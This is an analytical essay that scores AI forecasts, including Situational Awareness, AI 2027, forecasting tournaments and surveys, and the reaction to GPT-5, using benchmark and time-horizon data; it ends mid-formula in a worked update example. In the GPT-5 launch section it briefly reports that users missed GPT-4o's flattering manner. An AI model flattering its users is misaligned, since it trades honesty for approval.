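*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known forecast based on scaling. From 2023 to 2027, he expected a gain of two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from larger training runs and one to three from better algorithms. Together, these would improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-2. He also expected large gains from what he called unhobbling, which included letting models think for longer and use a computer. He concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

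Aschenbrenner's central prediction, another very large jump in ability, has held up well. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, and METR's latest figure for the best public models is 27 hours. He also correctly predicted, before o1 existed, that models would gain a great deal from thinking longer and working as agents.

Aschenbrenner's arithmetic looks less accurate. McCandlish, now at Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around $2 \times 10^{25}$. On those figures, most of the year's Claude models took less than five times as much compute to train as GPT-4, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2027. Other developers may have trained much larger models, and his forecast period hasn't ended.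 But at one of the leading companies, better methods must have contributed far more to progress than he expected, and raw compute far less. His method can produce a total that is about right even when the parts are wrong, but this might not happen again.

His revenue forecast was somewhat early. He predicted that a large technology company would reach $100 billion in annualised AI revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, or a similar calculation) by mid-2026. He based this on OpenAI's sales doubling every six months, an assumption he admitted was naive. Todd puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at around $65 billion in September. If that doubled every six months, it would pass $100 billion in early 2027, about half a year later than he predicted.

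Aschenbrenner's expectation that openly available models would fall far behind looks wrong so far, since the best Chinese ones trail by months. His defenders reply that some of those models were trained on the output of American ones, which would keep the gap small even if the Chinese developers hadn't caught up in research. Nobody can fairly score his claim that AGI by 2027 is plausible as right or wrong, because 2027 hasn't begun and "plausible" is hard to test.

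### *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it goes month by month. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) compared it with events up to August 2026 and concluded that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they were assessing their own work, though their conclusion was unfavorable to it.

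In the 16 months after the scenario was published, progress at 70–90% of its pace covered 11 to 14 months of its timeline, leaving the world two to five months behind. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that the world was four months behind. The two estimates come from different people using different methods, but they suggest that the gap hardly grew in the ten months between them.

The scenario has AI that codes better than the best human engineers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Dividing those 23 months by the same 0.9 and 0.7 gives 26 and 33 months, or some time between June 2027 and January 2028. This extrapolation may not hold, because the scenario's early months mostly continue existing trends, while its later ones depend on AI speeding up its own development. A good score on the early part shows that the authors read the trends well, but it is much weaker evidence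 that the feedback will be as strong as they assumed.

The authors draw different conclusions from the same grade. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030. These forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible.

*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Because delays can be much longer than accelerations, the median date usually falls later than the most likely one. Events should therefore lag behind a forecast of this kind more often than not, and progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace is about what we should expect even if the forecast was good.

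### Tournaments and surveys

Most forecasters answer checkable questions rather than write scenarios. Four large efforts of this kind have produced results worth scoring.

The oldest is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various catastrophic risks made predictions and tried to persuade each other. Ezra Karger and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The panel's size varies between rounds, but 264 experts and superforecasters answered both that round and the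 first one, in 2025.

Epoch AI graded a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers who had published at top conferences (more than 1,000, according to Todd) were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics.

| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | When AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | July 2025 |
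| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine learning research problems), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
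| Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The AI Digest forecasters were the most accurate by a wide margin. They overestimated one test, underestimated two and were almost exactly right on the others. They were also an unusual group. AI Digest recruited them mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their success on FrontierMath is slightly less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's announcement of o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Some of them therefore had to predict a rise to 40% from 24% rather than from 2%.

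The large miss was on Cybench, where forecasters expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters had left and found two likely causes. Some forecasters thought the tasks looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. The second is a forecast about company behaviour, which is easy to confuse with a forecast about what models can do.

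Forecasters did much worse in the Persuasion Tournament. The institute later scored four of the tournament's questions about AI tests, including the Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Anyone who failed to foresee the boom that followed ChatGPT would have got all four questions wrong, so the misses aren't independent evidence. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that superforecasters had the wrong picture of AI in 2022, but weaker evidence that general forecasting skill is useless for AI.

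Forecasters in 2022 also had little data to extrapolate from. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On three measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, with a jump between them and the second two to three times as steep. Nobody in 2022 could have fitted the second line. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so forecasts about messier work may prove to have underestimated progress by less than the table suggests.

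The question about mathematics has a different weakness. The researchers' median date was 28 years too late, but a question of the form "when will AI do this?" can be checked in 2026 only if AI has already done it. If researchers had given perfectly calibrated dates for 40 milestones, a few would still happen decades early by chance, and only those could be checked today. Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, and they show much smaller errors. The Olympiad and the Millennium problem are therefore better evidence that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress than that they were off by decades.

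### When forecasters bend the trend

The Expert AI Panel's answers assume oddly slow progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Reaching the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year would take a doubling about every seven months, which is the old long-run pace and slower than the pace since 2024. Before the survey closed, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

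For an 80% horizon of eight hours, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030 takes one and a quarter doublings in three and a half years, or one every 34 months. The superforecasters' answers imply one about every 15 months. Medians for separate questions don't have to form a single path, but these imply a large slowdown, and neither group had seen any sign of one in the data. They may have had good reasons to expect it, such as limits on chips or on suitable training tasks, but those limits would have to slow progress a great deal.

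The panel's AGI forecast is even later than its median date of 2050, because that date assumes most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's definition is also strict, requiring the AI to beat nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation that involves it, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

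### Money, jobs and public concern

Forecasts about the economy have a more mixed record, and the errors depend on which part of the economy people were asked about.

Revenue grew much faster than most forecasters expected. The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which is at the high end of the growth respondents suggested, gives only $19.2 billion. Superforecasters on the Expert AI Panel later expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, although AI capabilities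 were behind those in its scenario. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, a little over half of what Anthropic was earning.

Revenue is good evidence that customers find the models worth paying for, but weak evidence of how capable the models are, because sales can rise through lower prices, better products or more computing capacity while the underlying model stays the same.

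Forecasters outside the industry underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI, and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judged in October 2026 that they had been right. The median AI Digest forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

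Forecasters in the same survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. All three ratings went up. A common score for such forecasts is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The average for these three is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters, and OpenAI both wrote the scale and assigned the ratings.

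### Who came closest

Of the groups Todd scored, superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most, and AI experts somewhat less. He also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Expert AI Panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a more bullish forecast than most of the panel's. The score was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. He predicted 23% for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, and AI exceeded that by 30 points a year early. His forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 looked about right in October, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had also put only a 7% chance on AI solving a problem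 like the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two habits. In early 2025 he often forecast progress midway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one, which was a sensible hedge at the time. He also mistakenly read low benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees the first should expect something like the second to follow. Todd says he had corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

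His ranking of the groups may not last. In the spring of 2026, the superforecasters on the panel gave *earlier* dates than the experts for the eight-hour time horizon and for AGI. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

These scores don't settle whose AGI date to believe. Epoch AI split the AI Digest forecasters into those who expected machines that beat people at everything by 2030 and those who expected them later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, which could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's benchmarks can also disagree by decades about AGI. Eli Lifland's median at the time was around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several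 decades away. They differ largely over how much can be inferred about real work from a high benchmark score.

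## Was GPT-5 below trend, and how did forecasters respond?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Several forecasters had written down beforehand how well they expected it to do, and over the next eight months they publicly moved their timelines later, then earlier. Few other disappointing releases have left such a clear record of what people believed before, during and after.

### What OpenAI led people to expect

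GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a large improvement, so people expected the same of a model named GPT-5. In *GPT-5* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeated a rumour that OpenAI had at various times considered giving that name to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but had decided that none of them was good enough.

Sam Altman raised expectations further. Windows Central reported that on a podcast before the launch, he compared the model's development to the Manhattan Project and spoke of scientists who look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?" The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reported that he told journalists GPT-3 was like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 a college student, and GPT-5 "a PhD-level expert". On the launch livestream, he called it "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", as quoted in Pique Newsmagazine. OpenAI also had money at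 stake. It was valued at $300 billion and was reportedly discussing a share sale that would value it at $500 billion (Fortune, 2025).

These were product promises, and none of them gave a date for AGI. Altman told reporters that GPT-5 wasn't AGI, partly because it couldn't keep learning after its release, though Semafor also quoted him calling it "a significant step along the path to AGI". OpenAI had even lowered expectations for mathematics. In July, one of its experimental models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader of Redwood Research quoted the company's warning that GPT-5 was a different model and that it didn't plan to release anything so good at mathematics "for many months".

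OpenAI's own results contradicted the promise of an expert in anything on the day it was made. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" and described an internal test of knowledge work from more than 40 occupations, in which GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases. That was a strong result for 2025, but an expert in everything would match other experts much more often.

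### The launch and the talk of a slowdown

In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered several models. A program called a router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower model that reasoned before answering. The router malfunctioned at launch, so many people first judged GPT-5 by the faster, weaker model, and they couldn't easily tell which one they were using. OpenAI also withdrew its older models from ChatGPT without warning. Users complained, many because they missed GPT-4o's flattering manner, and OpenAI restored that model.

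The press soon concluded that AI progress as a whole might be slowing. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* (2025) collected examples: New Scientist reported that GPT-5's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", the New Yorker asked, "What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* even raised the possibility that chief executives who sell investors a vision they know is out of reach are committing securities fraud.

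Some of this coverage was careless. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, saying it made sense for people to focus on applications of AI instead of "abstract ideas like AGI". It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly, but added it after he complained.

Two days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete suggested that the mood after the launch had affected policy, pointing to the president's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, arguing that the officials had settled on their policy months before and that GPT-5 merely gave them a new talking point. His account seems more likely, since Sacks had been making the same argument since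 he joined the administration, but a new talking point can still make a policy harder to reverse.

### What the measurements showed

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4 held the previous record at 1 hour 50 minutes. At 80% reliability, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for o3.

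The table compares these results with what different people could have expected. The first two rows project forward from o3 over the 113 days to GPT-5's release, one using METR's long-run trend and the other using the faster trend since 2024.

| Baseline | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months since o3 | 2 h 13 min | 29 min |
| Doubling every four months since o3 | 2 h 55 min | 38 min |
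| Greenblatt's median before launch | 2 h 45 min | No forecast |
| Wildeford's forecast before launch | 2 h 54 min | No forecast |
| Greenblatt's mark for a jump far above trend | Over 6 h | No forecast |
| GPT-5 as measured | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |

GPT-5's time horizon at 50% reliability was just above the long-run trend and somewhat below the recent one. At 80%, it was below both. But METR's ranges were wide, from one hour to 4.5 hours at 50% and from eight to 65 minutes at 80%, so the results were compatible with either trend, though they ruled out a jump to six hours or more. Wildeford had given a 90% interval of 1.4 to 4.4 hours and reasonably counted the result as a successful forecast.

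Greenblatt had foreseen this difficulty in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025 and 2026?*, posted in the weeks before the launch. He warns in a footnote that the difference between a two-hour horizon and a three-hour one is "legitimately hard to measure", so a model far above trend would be much easier to recognise than one below it. Later corrections support this. One reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5's horizon rose to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly Greenblatt's median, if METR excluded spurious failures, though a fair comparison would exclude them for o3 too. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose by 77 minutes, more than the 42 minutes separating the two trends in the table.

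GPT-5 did much worse against *AI 2027*. The scenario had AI agents scoring 85% in mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, but ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been about 71%. That would undermine OpenAI's claim to a new record, because *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 a score of 74.5%. Epoch AI's independent tests also put GPT-5 behind Claude Opus 4.1.

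A chart published with the AI 2027 scenario showed an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Reaching that from GPT-5's 25 minutes would have taken more than three doublings in under five months, or one about every six weeks. The scenario's forecasters replied that the curve simplified their actual model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict that model's central path. They agreed that the world was moving more slowly than the scenario, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) later estimated that progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench, the shortfall didn't last long. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's scorecard, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% by the end of September, a score that Anthropic obtained with extra computing for each task.

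Journalists mostly judged GPT-5 against another baseline, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked the New Scientist reporter for examples, he named two tests. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93%. But no model could have repeated the earlier gains, because GPT-4's scores left room for at most 14 more points on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval.

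Time horizons don't have this ceiling. METR's figures were nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 137 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon doubled every 6.7 months over the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and every 6.1 months over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was slightly ahead of the earlier pace. Obsolete saw signs of a relative slowdown because the horizon grew about 33-fold over the first interval and 27-fold over the second. It noted that the second interval was shorter, and that difference is large enough to reverse its conclusion.

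### A cheaper product or the best OpenAI could do?

GPT-5 felt like a small step partly because OpenAI's earlier releases had already given users most of the improvement since GPT-4. If the company had not released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, its customers would have gone in one day from a model that could do five-minute tasks to one that could do two-hour tasks. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought frontier models had improved more in performance and usefulness between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

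OpenAI had also built the model to be cheap to run. Altman said the company was short of chips and, although it could "go make another giant model," it would have had to disappoint many of the people who wanted to use it, so it had tried to "optimize for inference cost." The launch data fit this account. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer tokens, and that with reasoning switched on its responses were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. For them the launch was an upgrade, even if experts who already used o3 were unimpressed.

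Sceptics could accept all of this and still ask why OpenAI gave its most valuable name to a small model. They argued that it had spent two years and a great deal of money trying to build something much better than GPT-4, and had failed. GPT-4.5 was a much larger model, and OpenAI dropped it from the standard ChatGPT menu the day GPT-5 arrived. Wildeford inferred from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had started from something smaller than GPT-4.5. The company might have preferred speed, or the larger model might not have helped enough to justify its cost. Greenblatt similarly took the choice as some evidence that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from bigger pretraining runs.

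However, OpenAI was holding back a model that was better than GPT-5, at least at mathematics: the experimental model that had won gold at the Olympiad. Wildeford also argued that a model trained with ten times as much computing power as GPT-4.5 wasn't yet possible in August 2025, because the necessary chips wouldn't be available until around the end of the year. If so, the lack of such a model doesn't show that OpenAI had run out of ideas.

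The sceptics' doubts about pretraining had some support. Greenblatt thought it was delivering weaker returns than it once had, and the loss figures that Pachocki later published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* showed little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But OpenAI's models kept improving through reinforcement learning, and the company's trouble with pretraining did not mean that AI in general had reached a limit. Daniel Eth, quoted by Mowshowitz in August 2025, wrote that if another laboratory released something better, the story could quickly change from AI hitting a wall to OpenAI losing its lead.

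### How forecasters lengthened their timelines

Wildeford left his median date for AGI at 2033 because GPT-5 had performed about as he expected. But he did reject one faster scenario. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly enough to bring an enormous leap in 2025. He argued that if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been a much bigger improvement than it was. Dropping a fast scenario should move a forecaster's median at least slightly later unless they had given that scenario hardly any weight, and Wildeford probably hadn't given it much.

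At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25%. In August he cut that to about 15%, but he lowered his estimate for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. He moved half of the ten percentage points he took from the years before 2029 to the next four years, and the other half to later dates.

He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. Going from GPT-5's 25 minutes at 80% reliability to a working month of 167 hours takes between eight and nine doublings. At that pace, this would take four years, until the summer of 2029. To get there by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, AI wouldn't be able to run AI research alone. He thought fully automating research engineering would probably take well over a year more, and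 automating the rest of the research perhaps another three to 18 months. Finishing all of this before 2029 would need a breakthrough or a good deal of luck.

A reader objected that Greenblatt was reading too much into one model, because OpenAI might have been trying to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, or to avoid alarming the public. Greenblatt replied in the comments at Redwood Research that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that he had used the release as an opportunity to write about the whole year.

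The pre-launch post supports him because it shows that he had begun to change his mind before GPT-5 was released. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had performed somewhat below what the fast scenario implied. No company had released a model that was much better because of pretraining, and OpenAI hadn't improved substantially on o3 at software engineering. He worried that he still held beliefs that these results should already have weakened, and said the weeks after GPT-5's release would be a good time to reassess.

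The two best-known *AI 2027* authors also moved their forecasts later. The table gives their dates, from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), along with Greenblatt's probabilities. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast | Early 2025 | July 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 |
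|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | About 25% | About 15% (August) | About 26% |
| Kokotajlo, median for AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 (August), 2030 (November), December 2030 (January) | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| Lifland, median for AGI | 2031 | 2033 (July), 2035 (November), January 2035 (January) | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
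| Kokotajlo, median for an Automated Coder | Not given | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, median for an Automated Coder | Not given | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |

GPT-5 had little to do with these changes in forecasts. Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July, before the launch, after he and his colleagues corrected errors in their forecasting model and evidence emerged that AI tools could slow programmers down. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt that August. Lifland later moved his to 2035 based on early results from a new model that the project was building.

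AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) shows how much of the change came from the modelling. For a milestone close to the Automated Coder, the new model with Lifland's typical settings gave a date five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up its own development less before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, as did counting the computing power that experiments need. Updated settings added the last year, of which 0.6 came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Only that 0.6, about an eighth of the total, resembles a reaction to disappointing models.

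Newspapers gave a simpler account, in which *AI 2027* had predicted AGI in 2027 and its authors had then backed down. Several articles compared 2027, the forecast's single most likely year, with a new median. The median of such a forecast normally falls later than its most likely year, so this comparison would have shown a delay even if nobody had changed their mind. Some articles also attributed results from Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo.

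### What changed over the winter

In October 2025 OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin cites both remarks to illustrate how quickly opinion reversed, and attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. In December, tens of thousands of programmers found that they could give the model a sizeable project and leave it to work.

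Wiblin attributes this to more data and computing rather than a new kind of breakthrough. Developers had made no visible progress, he says, on supposed obstacles such as AI's inability to keep learning after training. But the models became a little less likely to fail at each step of a long task, until handing over a well-specified job was quicker than doing it oneself. Small improvements at each step can have a large effect on long tasks. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61%. That could be enough to make a programmer who hadn't bothered with the agent start using it every day.

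The measured trend changed much less than the mood, but it depended heavily on which release came last. In November, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's successor for programming, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called it an on-trend improvement. The central estimates for o3 and this model alone gave a doubling time of nearly nine months. A few days later that month, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time was a little over four months.

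Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and Greenblatt revised his forecast again that month. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Part of the rise comes from a looser definition, which is met once a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave about 26% under his older, stricter definition, almost the same as in January 2025. But fewer than three years now remained instead of four, so the same probability implied faster progress than he had originally expected.

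Greenblatt wrote that one surprisingly good model would not have changed his view much, because some variation is normal. But Opus 4.5, OpenAI's Codex 5.2 and then Opus 4.6 all exceeded his expectations. He had also seen AI agents complete software projects that would take a person months or even years, including a compiler written almost entirely by Claude. In these projects, an agent could easily check its own work, so it could write tests, see what failed and keep going until it had fixed the problem.

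He said he had been wrong to expect time horizons on such easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. He also listed evidence on the other side: the models still had poor judgement about what was worth doing, this was improving more slowly than their other abilities, and most AI research can't be checked easily. That is probably why a 20-fold gap on some software tasks changed his estimate for the strict milestone by only 11 percentage points.

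The AI Futures Project moved in the same direction in April. After METR published its larger task suite and results for newer models, Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons steadily double every four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, roughly a third of his total shift. The lower requirement is a judgement about what the measurements mean, and someone could accept all of METR's data and still reject it.

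The AI Futures Project also considered developers' claims. It noted that some researchers it respected inside AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and were "doubling down". It gave this only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so the fact that some did was at least weak evidence for it.

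### Were the 2025 revisions mistakes?

None of the milestones in the table has a settled date yet, so nobody can say which set of forecasts was closer. A forecaster who moved to later dates and then to earlier ones didn't necessarily make a mistake. That depends on what the evidence supported in August 2025.

By that test, Greenblatt was right to lower his probability for 2029. His earlier estimate of 25% had rested partly on a scenario of very fast progress in 2025, with perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. That didn't happen, and even Opus 4.5, three months later, reached only about five hours. He had also said before the launch which results would raise or lower his estimate, so it is hard to accuse him of following the public mood.

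His forecast for the following years was weaker. By his own figures, horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, but he expected each later doubling to take 170 days because he suspected that o3 had been a one-off jump. This was a defensible reading of a few noisy points, but the pace he predicted was too slow. At that pace, GPT-5's horizon would have reached five hours in February 2026, nearly three months after Opus 4.5 got there. On METR's larger suite, the same pace would have reached Opus 4.6's 12 hours around the end of May, almost four months late. Giving more weight to that recent trend would have reduced the error.

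Epoch AI reviewed a survey of predictions for 2025 and concluded that forecasters as a group shouldn't update much from having overshot, though some individuals should. Wildeford had expected a model on trend, got one and kept his date. Greenblatt had seen much faster progress as a real possibility. GPT-5 could therefore be a good reason for some careful forecasters to lengthen their timelines, but not for others, depending on what they had expected.

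The AI Futures Project's corrections were sound regardless of how GPT-5 performed, because its earlier model ignored diminishing returns. The project's use of the trend was less sound. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, because reinforcement learning couldn't keep expanding so fast, but METR's measurements haven't clearly shown one so far.

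Kokotajlo also made a small error of method. He wrote in December that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast earlier when he revisited it within about three months. He did so in April. A forecaster who can already tell which way the next revision will probably go should make part of it immediately, because the current forecast should include everything the forecaster knows. Kokotajlo said he wanted to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, and that may be why he held back.

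In January 2026, Wiblin published a video explaining why timelines had been getting longer. He now calls it perhaps the "worst-timed thing" he has ever put out. One of its main arguments was that more than half of 2025's gains came from letting models use more computing on each answer, which would soon make them too expensive to use. Redwood Research later found that on METR's tasks, the cost of a successful AI attempt had stayed at around 3% of the cost of a human. Models were using more computing mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. By July, Wiblin had shortened his own timeline by about a year. METR's graph wasn't among his reasons, because the time horizon had kept doubling every four months, as he had expected.

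The press was wrong to conclude that AI was slowing down, even on the evidence available in August 2025. METR's result was already out when the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and it fell between the forecasts based on the old trend and those based on the faster one. Critics could fairly say that GPT-5 was not an expert in everything and that OpenAI had botched the launch. But to show a slowdown, they needed a measurement that was below the long-run trend by more than the margin of error. The closest result was an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, where that trend predicted 29.

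## How far should one weak release move a forecast?

A release slightly below trend usually justifies only a small change in a forecast, because one model's measurement is too noisy to distinguish between plausible rates of progress. GPT-5 is a convenient example because OpenAI released it only 3.7 months after o3 and METR tested both on the same tasks.

### The update from GPT-5, step by step

Suppose that just before the launch, a forecaster assigns a 20% probability to time horizons doubling every 12 months (AI has slowed down), 50% to every seven months (the long-run pace) and 30% to every four months (the recent pace).

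GPT-5 came out 3.7 months after o3. In that time, the horizon would grow by 0.31 doublings with a 12-month doubling time, 0.53 with a seven-month one, and 0.93 with a four-month one. METR measured horizons of 92 minutes for o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, a gain of 0.57 doublings, which is slightly above the seven-month prediction.

The forecaster also has to decide how far a measured gain can stray from the true pace. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 doublings. About two thirds of results then fall within a factor of 1.4 of the prediction. For a doubling time of $d$ months, the weight of a hypothesis after the release is

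$$\text{prior} \times e^{-(0.57 \,-\, 3.7/d)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

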